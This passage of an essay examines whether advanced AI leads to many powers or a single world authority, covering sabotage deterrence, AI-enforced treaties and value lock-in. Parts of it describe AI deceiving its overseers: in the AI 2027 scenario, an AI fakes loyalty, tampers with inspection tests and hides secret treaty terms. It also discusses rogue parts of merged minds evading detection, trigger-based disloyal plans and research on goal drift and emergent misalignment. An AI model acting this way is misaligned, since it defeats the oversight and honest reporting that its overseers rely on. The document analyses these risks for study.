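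Scholars soon disputed what the results meant for the theory. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 2009 comment on the article was titled *The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?* The political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed the book together with three others in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* the same year, and thought there was strong evidence that balance is not the normal condition of international politics. In Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), he added that a weak version of the theory might survive, in which states still watch their relative power and respond to changes in it, but nobody can infer that a balance will result. Applied to AI, the weak version predicts that rivals will try to hold back a leader, but not that they will succeed.

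Other states may not even try to balance against a leader that seems harmless. The United States has been the strongest state since the Cold War ended, yet a 2019 Oxford University Press review found that other states had made only very limited attempts to balance against it. The political scientist Stephen Walt has long argued that states balance against threats, and that power is only one part of a threat. In *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (2026), he says nobody should be surprised at how the world is reacting to Donald Trump's threats. If Walt is right, an AI power that shared its medicines and made no demands might grow much further than an aggressive one before an alliance formed against it.

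### Deterrence by sabotage

A weaker state might also be able to stop a leader on its own, by sabotaging the leader's AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They argue that rivals have reason to attack any bid for superintelligence, because every state is in danger if the builders lose control of the system, and every other state is at their mercy if they keep it. Builders who expect such an attack have less reason to make the attempt.

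The rival could start small, using spies to find out what the project was doing and then hackers or insiders to quietly spoil its training runs, much as the Stuxnet computer worm sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. It could then bomb the data centre and, as a last resort, threaten targets unrelated to AI.

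Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the leader could protect itself. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still compromise it, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

If they are right, sabotage avoids the main weakness of alliances. In the example with 35, 25, 20 and 20 per cent, the leader had to buy off only one rival to win a war. To finish its AI project under MAIM, it would have to buy off all three, because any one of them could wreck it. But any rival could also start a conflict in error, for instance by mistaking a data centre that serves ordinary customers for part of a bid for domination. Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing this risk through inspections. AI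 systems might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a site complied, without revealing the owner's secrets.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising, because states that expect sabotage have less reason to race, but raises several objections. Sabotage could escalate into war. It would probably slow AI progress without stopping it for good. And if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could deter each other only by threatening missile strikes, a dangerously unstable situation.

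*Superintelligence Strategy* contains replies to some of this. To make escalation less likely, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance which steps they would take, and to build large data centres far from cities. They want better cyberweapons so that nobody needs to use missiles. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. But that treaty concerned large physical installations. A state could hardly promise to leave its software insecure, since that would expose it to criminals as well as rivals, and AI that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders. A project might also recover quickly from an attack if it kept copies of its model elsewhere.

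There is little disagreement about how long the standoff could last. Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend it to continue for decades, and they expect it to push states towards inspections and verified agreements while it lasts. So MAIM might keep one power from reaching superintelligence far ahead of the others, but whether several powers would remain afterwards depends on the agreements they reach during the standoff.

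### How long is a long time?

China's balance of power lasted about three centuries before Qin's reforms. If AI speeds up events enough, that much history might fit into a few years or less. Patel summarised the view of Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, as roughly a thousand years of intellectual or social progress in a month during an intelligence explosion. At that rate, three centuries would take about nine days. If events moved only ten times faster than now, they would take thirty years.

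Christiano called his view perhaps less extreme than Shulman's, but he does not think of the multipolar period as lasting for centuries of calendar time. He told Patel that a hundred calendar years "is further ahead than I ever think". He expects societies to take a long time to learn how to avoid war, but he also expects AI to do much of the thinking and so get them there sooner. The period might therefore be long mainly in the amount of thought and negotiation it contains. He and Shulman differ mostly over the odds of a very fast takeoff driven by software. Christiano guessed that Shulman would put them at about 60 per cent, and he put them at 20 or 30 per cent himself.

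Advanced AI would speed up diplomacy more than physical production. AI systems could draft and reject a thousand treaties in an afternoon, but they would still have to wait for concrete to set and for factories to build robots. A decade might contain centuries' worth of diplomacy and only a few rounds of rearmament. That would help the weaker powers, because they could form a new alliance long before the leader had built a new army. They would have much less time if the leader's strength came mainly from software.

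States would also lose time if people insisted on approving every alliance. A parliament that takes a month to debate a treaty would be far too slow if the balance of power shifted every week. States could let their AI systems make alliances for them, but then citizens might not hear about an alliance until another had replaced it. Christiano said that people would probably need more than a century of subjective time to think before he would be happy to hand the world over to machines. AI systems might do a century's worth of thinking in days, but people would still need a hundred years.

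## The case that many powers eventually become one

Christiano expects many powers to last for a long time, but he told Patel that in the very long run he expects "something more like strong world government". If he is right about both, the period of many powers will be long but temporary. Alliances and sabotage might hold back every would-be conqueror for centuries, and the surviving powers could still end up under one authority.

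Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is the general claim that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. It has no date attached, and a singleton formed by conquest, treaty or a convergence of values would confirm it. His main evidence is that political units have grown, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and regional alliances. He thinks better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI could help a singleton form, while widespread cryptography could hinder one that relied on central control. Demand for one might also grow after a disaster, since the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war.

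Wendt cites an estimate by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro that the Earth had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. That is an average of one halving about every 260 years, and at that pace the number would reach one in about 2,000 years. Wendt's own tentative guess for a world state is 100 to 200 years, so he must expect the process to speed up about tenfold. However, the number rose in the twentieth century as colonies became independent, and the long-term decline could stop at three or four large blocs.

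### A state that is entered but never left

Another argument for the hypothesis doesn't depend on a historical trend. Suppose a singleton can never end once it has formed, because it can stop any rival before the rival becomes dangerous. Suppose also that a plural world always has some chance of unifying. The world can then go from plural to unified but never back. If the chance of unification is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance that the world is still plural after *n* years is 0.999^*n*, which is about 37 per cent after 1,000 years and less than 0.01 per cent after 10,000. If the yearly chance were a tenth as large, reaching the same percentages would take about ten times as long.

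But the same reasoning makes any permanent condition look inevitable, and plurality could be permanent too, either through defence dominance or through the scattering of space colonists that Finnveden and colleagues describe in their Forethought paper. Suppose that each year an unsettled world has a 0.1 per cent chance of unifying and a 0.2 per cent chance of becoming permanently plural. The chance that it ever unifies is then only one in three, however much time passes. Human extinction, if no AI civilisation outlived it, would be another permanent condition and would lower the chances of both.

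The argument also relies on singletons never breaking up. If a plural world unifies with yearly chance *u* and a united one breaks up with yearly chance *b*, the world is united for a fraction *u*/(*u* + *b*) of the time in the long run. That is half the time if both chances are 0.1 per cent, and about 91 per cent of the time if break-up is a tenth as likely as unification.

A third assumption is that the yearly chance of unification does not fade. It might fade, because powers that have lived side by side for a thousand years may have found ways to keep doing so. If the chance starts at 0.1 per cent and halves every century, the total chance of unification never passes about 18 per cent. Doubt about the whole model also limits the estimate, since someone who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that unification is impossible should never put its probability above 60 per cent.

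So a long future tells us very little about whether many powers will become one, unless we also have reason to think that the forces uniting them will be stronger than those keeping them apart. Wendt gives the most ambitious account of such uniting forces.

### Wendt's struggle for recognition

Wendt defines a world state as an organisation with a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. Countries could keep their own cultures, economies and even armies, as long as a common procedure produced binding decisions about the use of force. He thinks the European Union is not far from meeting this standard in its region, and that a completed, global version of it would be a world state.

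He first argues that war becomes more destructive over time, because states that cannot trust one another have to arm, and those with worse technology risk defeat. Missiles and nuclear weapons have made states almost as easy to destroy as individuals are to kill. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes argued that individuals who can easily kill one another should accept a common government for their own safety, and the same reasoning now seems to apply to states.

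Wendt does not think fear is enough to unite states. Nuclear powers can deter one another, so they may prefer a standoff to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. And even if everyone would be safer under a common government, nobody wants to disarm before that government exists.

Wendt therefore adds a second motive, taken from the philosopher Hegel. People and groups want recognition, meaning that others accept them as subjects with rights who cannot be killed or used at will. Those who lack it will struggle for it, and holding them down takes a lot of resources. Even the master gains little, because he does not value the respect of people he considers worthless. Wendt concludes that an empire that conquered the world without treating the people it ruled as equals would eventually break apart.

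Wendt describes five stages. In the first, states recognise no rights in one another and conquer whomever they can. In the second, rivals of equal strength wear each other out and agree to respect each other's sovereignty, though they still fight limited wars. In the third, citizens who object to dying in these wars gradually push their governments into settling disputes peacefully. A peaceful world is still exposed to any state that turns aggressive, so in the fourth stage states promise to defend one another. But each state can still withdraw, rearm and decide alone whom to kill, so weaker states and individuals press for an authority that can enforce their rights. That authority would be the world state, the fifth stage. The great powers have the least to gain and hold out longest, but Wendt expects them to give way as destructive weapons spread and smaller states band together into new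 great powers.

Wendt is a leading member of the constructivist school of political science, which holds that human ideas and choices shape what states are and want. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that Wendt's theory conflicts with this view, because very little besides death is beyond the power of human free will. Wendt's answer, in the original article, is that people choose the route and the speed, and that the world may slip back a stage or two on the way. This makes the theory very hard to refute, because he can call any setback temporary.

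AI would weaken at least two of the steps. Citizens have less reason to object to limited wars if machines do the fighting and cities are spared. Wendt expects an empire to break up because repression is hard to sustain, but automated police could make it easy. Rulers who could design their subjects' minds might never face a demand for recognition. On the other hand, AI could put terrible weapons in the hands of small groups, and Wendt relies on that threat to win over the great powers. A single world state might then form, as he predicts, even though his reason for expecting it to be an equal one fails.

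### Avoiding the cost of war

When Patel asked why one government should ever replace many, Christiano gave the simpler reason that war is very destructive and nearly everyone would like less of it. He sees war as a problem partly of technology and partly of social organisation, and expects humanity to solve it eventually.

A small example shows how the cost of war could favour a common authority. Two powers dispute territory worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of it. If the stronger side has a 60 per cent chance of winning, war is worth 48 to it on average and 32 to its rival. Any peaceful split that gives the stronger side between 48 and 68 leaves both at least as well off as fighting. The two sides can agree on such a split without a government.

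The deal is more likely to fail when the balance of strength shifts. Suppose the stronger side will have an 80 per cent chance of winning next year. It could then reopen the bargain and leave its rival with as little as 16, so the rival does better by fighting now for an expected 32. The stronger side would promise it 35 for ever, since that still leaves 65 for itself, but next year nothing would force it to keep the promise. An authority that could enforce the promise would let both sides avoid a war. Because AI could change the balance of strength every few months, such an authority might be more valuable than ever.

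The cost of war gives the powers a reason to want binding promises, and a world government is one way to get them. If the powers can find another way, that cost gives them no further reason to unite.

### Treaties that AI enforces

AI might be able to bind two separate governments to a treaty. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines two countries that agree on a treaty and then build all their military and police systems, including robots, to uphold it. Each country checks that the other has done so. Inspectors would have to understand an AI's inner workings well enough to know what it would do in a crisis, which MacAskill thinks future research could make possible.

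*AI 2027* gives an example in the ending where the United States slows down. In December 2027, American and Chinese diplomats consider several ways to verify a joint slowdown. They could rely on spies, switch off their chips, fit the chips with monitoring devices or question officials with AI lie detectors. Neither government trusts these methods enough, and neither wants to be seen giving in, so they do nothing.

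By July 2028 the United States and China each have a superintelligence. China's AI secretly doesn't care about China, and it offers the American AI a deal. They agree that the American AI will get most of the resources in space, because its side is stronger, and the Chinese AI will get the rest. Neither trusts the other, so they plan to design a third AI together, called Consensus-1, whose first priority is to enforce the treaty whatever orders or retraining it later receives. Factories begin to make chips that can run only treaty-compliant AI. Both countries replace their old chips at the same pace, so that neither can gain by backing out halfway. They don't have to find every old chip, because once a large majority on both sides run the new AI, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war at home.

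Both governments survive this deal, but they may no longer be two separate powers. Consensus-1 can overrule either government. If it can also defeat any threat to the treaty, and the treaty settles who owns what, the arrangement fits Bostrom's definition of a singleton, and the two powers have become one without either annexing the other. The same would be true of a treaty meant to keep every nation independent forever, if a single AI had the power to enforce it on all of them. People who expect lasting plurality and people who expect a singleton could both see that world as confirming their view.

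The story also shows how inspection could fail. A month before the deal, the Americans suspect that China's AI is faking its loyalty and offer a set of tests. China has older models run the tests in its own data centres, and the results look fine. The Americans point out that the suspect AI has been in charge of security there and could have tampered with the tests. China's leaders then sign a treaty that the same AI helped to write, and it never tells them about the secret terms. Each AI protects itself by helping to design the enforcer, but China's leaders have no comparable protection. Even when both sides have inspected a treaty, their AIs may be the only ones who understand it.

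Kokotajlo's group details its slower plan in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down about 98.5 per cent of the existing ones, and move them to data centres that the other side could audit. Around 2040, once governments were very sure their AI systems were trustworthy, they would hand them what the plan calls the "sovereignty layer". AI would control the nuclear missiles and could refuse an order to launch them, while presidents and party leaders would still make ordinary policy.

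The plan has to reach that point before the agreement falls apart. Astral Codex Ten gives two discouraging precedents. Russia suspended its part in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran after only about two years. The 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors miss are another danger, though the planners calculate that a cheating country would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage.

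Better algorithms would shorten that time. If someone could train a dangerous AI on an ordinary university's computers, no inspector could find every machine that mattered. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one commenter raised a related problem with a stricter scheme that would place Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. If researchers there discovered an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would learn of it, and either could use it in secret. The best chance for a treaty might therefore come early, while dangerous AI still needs enormous data centres. If so, the yearly chance of peaceful unification would fall with time, and a long future would add little to the total chance.

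### Minds that merge

AI systems might also go further than a treaty and become a single mind. People can pool what they know only by talking, writing or showing, which is slow. Two AI systems of compatible design could pass each other their internal states, the patterns of numbers that represent what they are working on. They could read each other's code, run shared copies, and even adopt a joint set of goals, presumably after bargaining over each side's share. If joining gets each member more of what it wants than staying out, the union grows, and every new member makes it harder for the rest to stay out.

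The origin of multicellular life gives some idea of how large the change could be. For most of the history of life, nearly every organism was a single cell that had to feed, defend and reproduce itself. In some lineages, cells began to stay together and divide the work. A liver cell can specialise because other cells bring it food and fight off infections, and the animal it belongs to is far larger than any bacterium. Human minds resemble free-living cells, since each has to cope with almost everything that happens to it. Minds that shared their internal states could specialise much further inside a larger mind. They would also avoid much of the principal–agent problem that has limited empires.

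But multicellular life produced many large organisms, never a single one, and bacteria still flourish alongside them. The cells of an animal also come from one fertilised egg and carry almost the same genes, so they have little reason to compete. Copies of one AI would be in a similar position, but two rival AI systems would start with different goals and probably different designs. Engineers have had the most success merging the weights of models trained from a common starting point, so rivals might find it easier to build a joint successor, as they do in *AI 2027*, than to merge.

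Slime moulds may be a better model for rivals. In some species the cells live separately while there is food, crawl together into one body when it runs out, and later scatter again as spores. Minds might likewise join for a war or a large engineering project and separate afterwards. The world would then alternate between one power and many, and the argument that assumes unity is permanent once reached would not apply.

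A union meant to be permanent would still have to control its own parts. Cancer begins when cells go back to multiplying for themselves and harm the body. A part of a merged mind might similarly start to make extra copies of itself, or divert computing power to its own projects. It could be much harder to detect than a tumour, because it would know how the union looked for rogue parts. Whether any union could prevent this for ever depends on whether AI can hold its aims fixed. Size makes prevention harder, because the parts of a very large mind would have to make most of their decisions without waiting for signals from the rest. A signal needs about a fifteenth of a second to reach the far side of the Earth, but more than sixteen minutes to cross a shell of computers built around the Sun at the Earth's distance.

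Merging would also be dangerous for rivals, because each must first open itself to inspection and so reveal secrets it would badly need if the talks failed. AI systems can also cheat in a way that people cannot, by sending one copy into the union and hiding another outside it. A merger therefore depends on the same search for hidden chips as a treaty does, and raises the same doubts about verification.

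### Agreements short of union

Powers that can deal with their worst dangers one at a time have less reason to unite. Christiano told Patel that one might hope for agreements "danger by danger". But he added that AI could create new dangers so quickly that states might prefer one broad agreement about AI itself.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and forbid dangerous research. People would keep the AI applications they already use. Much of the proposal concerns verification, because the members would not trust one another. The agreement would tightly limit one technology and leave each government sovereign in nearly everything else. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever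 Politicians Are* argues that inspections of whole laboratories already make a verified slowdown technically possible, so only political will is missing.

That will is still weak. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, advise the two governments to limit their new dialogue on AI to a modest exchange of technical best practice and to avoid anything like an arms-control deal. They would also exclude export controls from the talks. Even scholars who favour more global authority disagree about how much the world needs. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, distinguishes those who envisage a formal world state from those who argue for something much looser.

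Wendt would answer that loose arrangements do not last, because a state that can leave an agreement remains a threat to the others. Some problems on Bostrom's list would also be hard to handle one treaty at a time, such as a race to seize resources in space or competition that slowly selects for a kind of life nobody wants. And limited agreements can grow. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill suggests that if the world at first committed itself only to a few minimal moral norms, those norms might lead to much more.

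The powers might also see that growth coming and resist it. Bostrom thinks a singleton is likely, but he acknowledges that a bad one would be dangerous. When one state among many ruins its economy or falls to a tyrant, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can intervene, and reformers can learn from better-run countries. None of that would be possible if the whole world were one state. A good singleton could reduce the risk by keeping a variety of societies within it, but the powers would have to trust it to do so before they joined. Powers that lacked that trust might devote their best years of AI research to defences that no future union could overcome.

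## Whether change can ever be stopped

No political order has lasted more than a few thousand years, and the longest-lived ones changed their rulers, laws and gods. For history to settle, under one power or many, something has to end that pattern. Hanson doubts that AI would end it while societies still compete. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a dominant power could use AI to keep any of a wide range of values in force for millions of years.

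### Hanson's case for endless change

Hanson set out much of his case in replies to MacAskill and to Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Both argue that minds running on computers need never die, so their values could last as long as they do. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson answers that a long life does not keep values fixed. Firms, cities and nations outlive their members, but their values often change greatly. People's values change within their lifetimes. Software never ages, yet programmers keep altering it, and old programs stop working as the systems around them change. Hanson also sees many good reasons to doubt that AI systems will hold their values in a separate module that learning cannot change, as some people expect.

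Hanson also argues that preventing change would make a society less productive. Karnofsky had imagined a government that rules digital people inside a virtual world. Whenever something forbidden was about to happen, such as the ruling religion losing its dominance, the government would restore that world to an earlier state. In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* (2021), Hanson replies that these people would have jobs. He expects copies of human minds to do nearly all the work in such an economy, including building and powering the computers they run on. Workers restored to their state a generation earlier wouldn't know how to use newer equipment, so a society that let its workers keep learning would produce more and eventually outcompete theirs.

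The same reasoning applies to spies and censors. Hanson thinks many totalitarian governments have already lost to outside competitors because repression used so many of their resources. Over a long enough time, competition favours whatever spreads, and an order that devotes many of its resources to preventing change spreads slowly.

This argument has a gap, because some features of a society take few resources to preserve. Hanson accepts that a regime could control the colour of its citizens' virtual wallpaper with very few. Keeping the same family on the throne might take only slightly more. A commenter on his post suggested that a government could also reset people's minds while keeping the results of their research, making even the extreme case less wasteful. Competition would then remove only the values that interfere with work or war.

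Hanson's work on what he calls cultural drift gives a reason to think values might keep changing even if competition ended. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a forum post about one of his talks, explains that cultures used to compete, and famine and war removed those whose customs served them badly. There are now far fewer cultures, and famine and war are rarer, so customs still change but little removes the harmful changes. Hanson takes falling birth rates as a sign that this is happening. If he is right, values would keep changing in a united world, with less pressure to keep them useful. But he is describing people who pick up their values from one another, and AI officials built to hold particular goals might not change in the same way.

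Settling space would make control harder still. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson points out that a central government could not approve the decisions of distant colonies without enormous delays. A colony 25 light-years away would wait at least fifty years for an answer. He adds that one lasting failure could undo every success, because the descendants of a single runaway colony could settle everything else. If each colony had a 0.1 per cent chance of escaping for good, a government would have a 1 per cent chance of losing at least one colony out of ten, and a 63 per cent chance of losing at least one out of 1,000. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) had already pictured the edge of such an expansion as a wave of colonists "hindered only by nature and each other".

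A government could avoid this problem by letting nobody leave. In *Our Likely Future Filter*, Hanson asks what might stop a civilisation like ours from spreading to the stars, and his main answer is a stable, restrictive world government. States have been growing larger and more capable, and he expects this to continue even if AI systems come to dominate society. Once nothing was left to invent, a world government would no longer need to be flexible and would only have to maintain its abilities and its control of the Earth. Hanson calls such a government "immortal".

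Hanson fears that a regime without rivals could stop change, though he doubts that one with rivals could. He therefore objects to MacAskill's hope that some authority might restrain competition between nations while humanity works out what it values, because an authority strong enough to do that might also stop values from changing.

### Why earlier regimes fell

In their Forethought paper, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that past regimes were unstable, but argue that a society with advanced AI could remove each of the four causes of instability they discuss.

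Foreign powers are the most obvious cause of change. Hitler said his empire would last a thousand years, but it fell after twelve because it lost a war. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies overthrew it. Outsiders can also change a country by example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. Japan almost completely gave up guns during its isolation and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

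A world government would have no foreign rivals, at least on Earth. None has existed so far, but Finnveden and colleagues consider this weak evidence about the future, since nobody had the technology to run one until recently. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), agrees with Hanson that competition between societies is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. He thinks this competition might still end without a world government. The major powers might agree to divide the galaxy and find a way to enforce the agreement, or settlements in space might prove much easier to defend than to attack.

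The next cause is ageing and death. Even a dictator with no rivals has to hand over power eventually, and the successor may want something else. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Formation Research, an organisation that studies lock-in, gives the example of North Korea, where successive leaders differed in personality, health and competence despite the regime's efforts at continuity. AI officials would not age, and medicine might stop human rulers from ageing too. But ending ageing may matter less than it seems, since an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, found that it would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer.

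Ageing has a larger effect on whole populations, because children do not just repeat their parents' opinions. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. Moral progress may work the same way. People who could choose the values of every new mind, human or artificial, might unintentionally end this process by choosing values they considered decent.

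New technology has also upset many settled arrangements. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would end at technological maturity, but Finnveden and colleagues think new technology could stop upsetting political arrangements before then. When two factions are roughly equal, a new invention can give the advantage to the one whose values it suits. It is much less likely to help a powerless faction overtake a government that already has as many loyal AI workers as it wants.

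The last of the four causes is rebellion. AI soldiers and officials would not mutiny if they were reliably loyal, but rebels sometimes win even when a government's supporters fight for it. To prevent that, a government would need to be far stronger than its population and able to foresee rebellions.

As an extreme case, Finnveden and colleagues consider assigning one AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting eight advanced chips cost about $10 an hour, and they thought those chips could do at least about as much computing as a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost some $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's output. But they cite estimates that the price of computing has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade, and a hundredfold fall would cut the bill to $7 trillion a year. They doubt that a government would need nearly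 this much surveillance, since it could focus on stopping people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising rival forces or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. They are most uncertain about hacking, because a single attack might do worldwide damage if power were centralised.

Natural disasters would be easier to survive. Ord puts the existential risk from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that rate never changed, a civilisation would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving them for a million years. Machines should do much better than people, because supervolcanoes and most large asteroids threaten humanity mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. An AI civilisation could run on nuclear power or stored fuel until sunlight returned.

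Karnofsky adds that elected governments also cause change, more gently, by continually trying to make life better. If technology had already delivered most possible improvements, voters might come to prefer keeping things as they were.

### Keeping a perfect copy

A regime that survived all this would still need a record of what it was supposed to preserve. Written records are poorly suited to this because they can't cover every question that later comes up. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of genetic engineering, and they didn't write down enough for anyone to be sure. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds instead. If scientists learn to copy a human brain into a computer, a regime could keep copies of its founders and consult them. If not, it could keep an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders to learn exactly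 what they meant.

Computers store such a mind as a very long string of ones and zeros, or bits, and any bit might flip by accident. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and trust the majority. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two fail:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03 per cent.

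With five copies, at least three have to fail, and the chance drops to about 0.001 per cent. With seven it is about 0.00003 per cent. Each extra pair of copies makes an error roughly thirty times less likely, so a little more storage greatly improves reliability.

Preserving data for millions of years is therefore not very difficult. If a computer keeps 29 copies of a trillion-bit file, about the size of a medium-sized language model, and checks and repairs them once a year, the chance that even one bit goes permanently wrong in a million years is less than 1 in 10,000. Engineers have much more efficient codes than simple repetition, and they can protect calculations in a similar way by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer.

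These figures depend on the copies failing independently, but a meteorite that hits a data centre would destroy every copy inside it. Finnveden and colleagues propose spreading the copies across the Earth, and eventually across space, so that only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Formation Research accepts this argument and adds that nobody has worked explicitly on the error correction of digital minds since the paper appeared.

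### Why a perfect copy can still change its mind

Error correction ensures that a computer stores its data accurately and runs its program as written. But a program running as written can still learn something that changes its goals.

Suppose a constitution gives every person one vote, and an AI has to enforce it. A citizen then makes a million digital copies of herself, and they all register to vote. The text of the constitution hasn't changed, but the AI has to decide whether the copies are persons. Its answer may depend on what it has learned about minds since the founders wrote the rule, and even on the order in which it learned those things. Most goals refer to concepts such as "person" or "harm", so if the AI's understanding of them shifts, its goals may shift too.

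Human values change for many reasons, including hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. Finnveden and colleagues think these tendencies to change probably helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and that designers who understood how training forms an AI's goals could leave many of them out. But designers could not leave out learning, because an AI that learned nothing would soon be useless in a changing world. If the AI's goals were held in a module separate from the rest of its thinking, which Hanson doubts, learning might not change them. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if AI values are too, nobody can be sure that new experience will never change them.

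Finnveden and colleagues therefore look for ways to keep an institution stable even if its individual AI systems sometimes drift. One way is to reset those systems often. An AI that checks tax returns could go back to a thoroughly tested state every evening. An AI engineer who spends years on one problem cannot do that without forgetting the work, so copies that know less about the problem would supervise it. They might not understand every design, but they could refuse to approve anything that looked dangerous.

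The institution could start up a fresh copy of the original mind for important decisions. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. Like the ghosts, the copy would need to hear what had happened since its time, and whoever told it could influence its answer. Finnveden and colleagues suggest waking several copies, giving each the facts and arguments in a different order, and letting them compare their conclusions. If the conclusions depended on the order, the institution would know that something other than the founders' values was affecting them.

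It could also put decisions to a vote among many AI systems. Voting works well against random drift, for the same reason that spare copies protect a stored bit. But if the systems all meet an argument that persuades them, they will change their minds together, and adding more voters will not help.

The remaining option is inspection. Testers could put copies of an AI through thousands of simulated crises and read its internal computations while it decided what to do. Simulations alone could miss some disloyal plans. For example, an AI might stay loyal until someone showed it the factors of an enormous number that nobody had been able to factor. The AI could check the factors by multiplying them, but the testers could not simulate this event because they could not find the factors. They would have to discover the plan by reading the AI's internal computations. Finnveden and colleagues think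 it more likely than not that an institution willing to commit large resources could develop AI it understood well enough to do this.

If none of these methods settled a case, the institution could avoid the subject. It could ban an argument that kept changing its officials' minds, stop all philosophical research, or even halt all technological and social change. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few institutions would choose this, but the option is important to their argument. Careful thought might bring everyone to similar conclusions, in which case only institutions that refused to think could preserve other values.

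Some of these methods could also be terrible for the AI systems. Testing and repeatedly resetting a mind that can suffer might be a serious wrong. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this, but discuss the methods because an unscrupulous ruler might use them.

### Tests of drift in current AI systems

Researchers have begun to look for drift in language models over very short periods. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents a goal and then put them in situations that pushed them towards a competing one. The best performer, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal in the hardest setting for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), about the length of a novel. All the models drifted to some degree, and the drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns of behaviour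 already in the record of the task.

The models' weights did not change during the experiment, so deleting the record would have restored the original model and removed the drift completely. A system that kept learning by changing its own weights would be a harder case.

Another experiment comes closer to that problem. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure computer code without warning the user. Although the training had nothing to do with politics or ethics, the model afterwards sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave troubling answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The code was the same in both cases, so the change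 in behaviour seems to have depended on the assistant's apparent motives in the examples.

This supports the worry that learning a narrow skill can change values. It also gives some support to one of the remedies, because the researchers still had the original model and saw the difference at once when they put the same questions to both versions. But they knew which change to look for, while an institution would have to notice unexpected changes in systems that might be trying to hide them.

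Neither experiment is much evidence of what would happen over centuries. Even if a far larger test ran 1,000 learning systems for a year each and none drifted, the yearly chance of drift could plausibly be as high as 0.3 per cent. At that rate, about a quarter of such systems would drift within a century and 95 per cent within a thousand years. Supervision by earlier copies might catch them, but nobody has yet run a learning AI that way for even a decade.

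### How confident the defenders of lock-in are

Finnveden and colleagues call two parts of their argument solid: that information can be preserved, and that a dominant institution could resist disruption. They are less sure that AI systems would remain faithful to the stored values. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot show that they have found every possible source of drift.

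Their confidence also depends on the timescale. They are especially confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could do so by giving up growth and new ideas. To last trillions of years, it would have to leave Earth before the sun destroyed it, and it might encounter aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. More cautiously, they say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent.

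These are all judgements about what is feasible. Finnveden and colleagues do not claim that anyone will build such an institution, and they accept that few people may want one they could not later change. They also think it is reasonable to argue that competition will push life towards maximum reproduction, or that moral reflection will bring everyone to the same goal. But they think it unlikely that the choices of intelligent life will remain unpredictable for ever.

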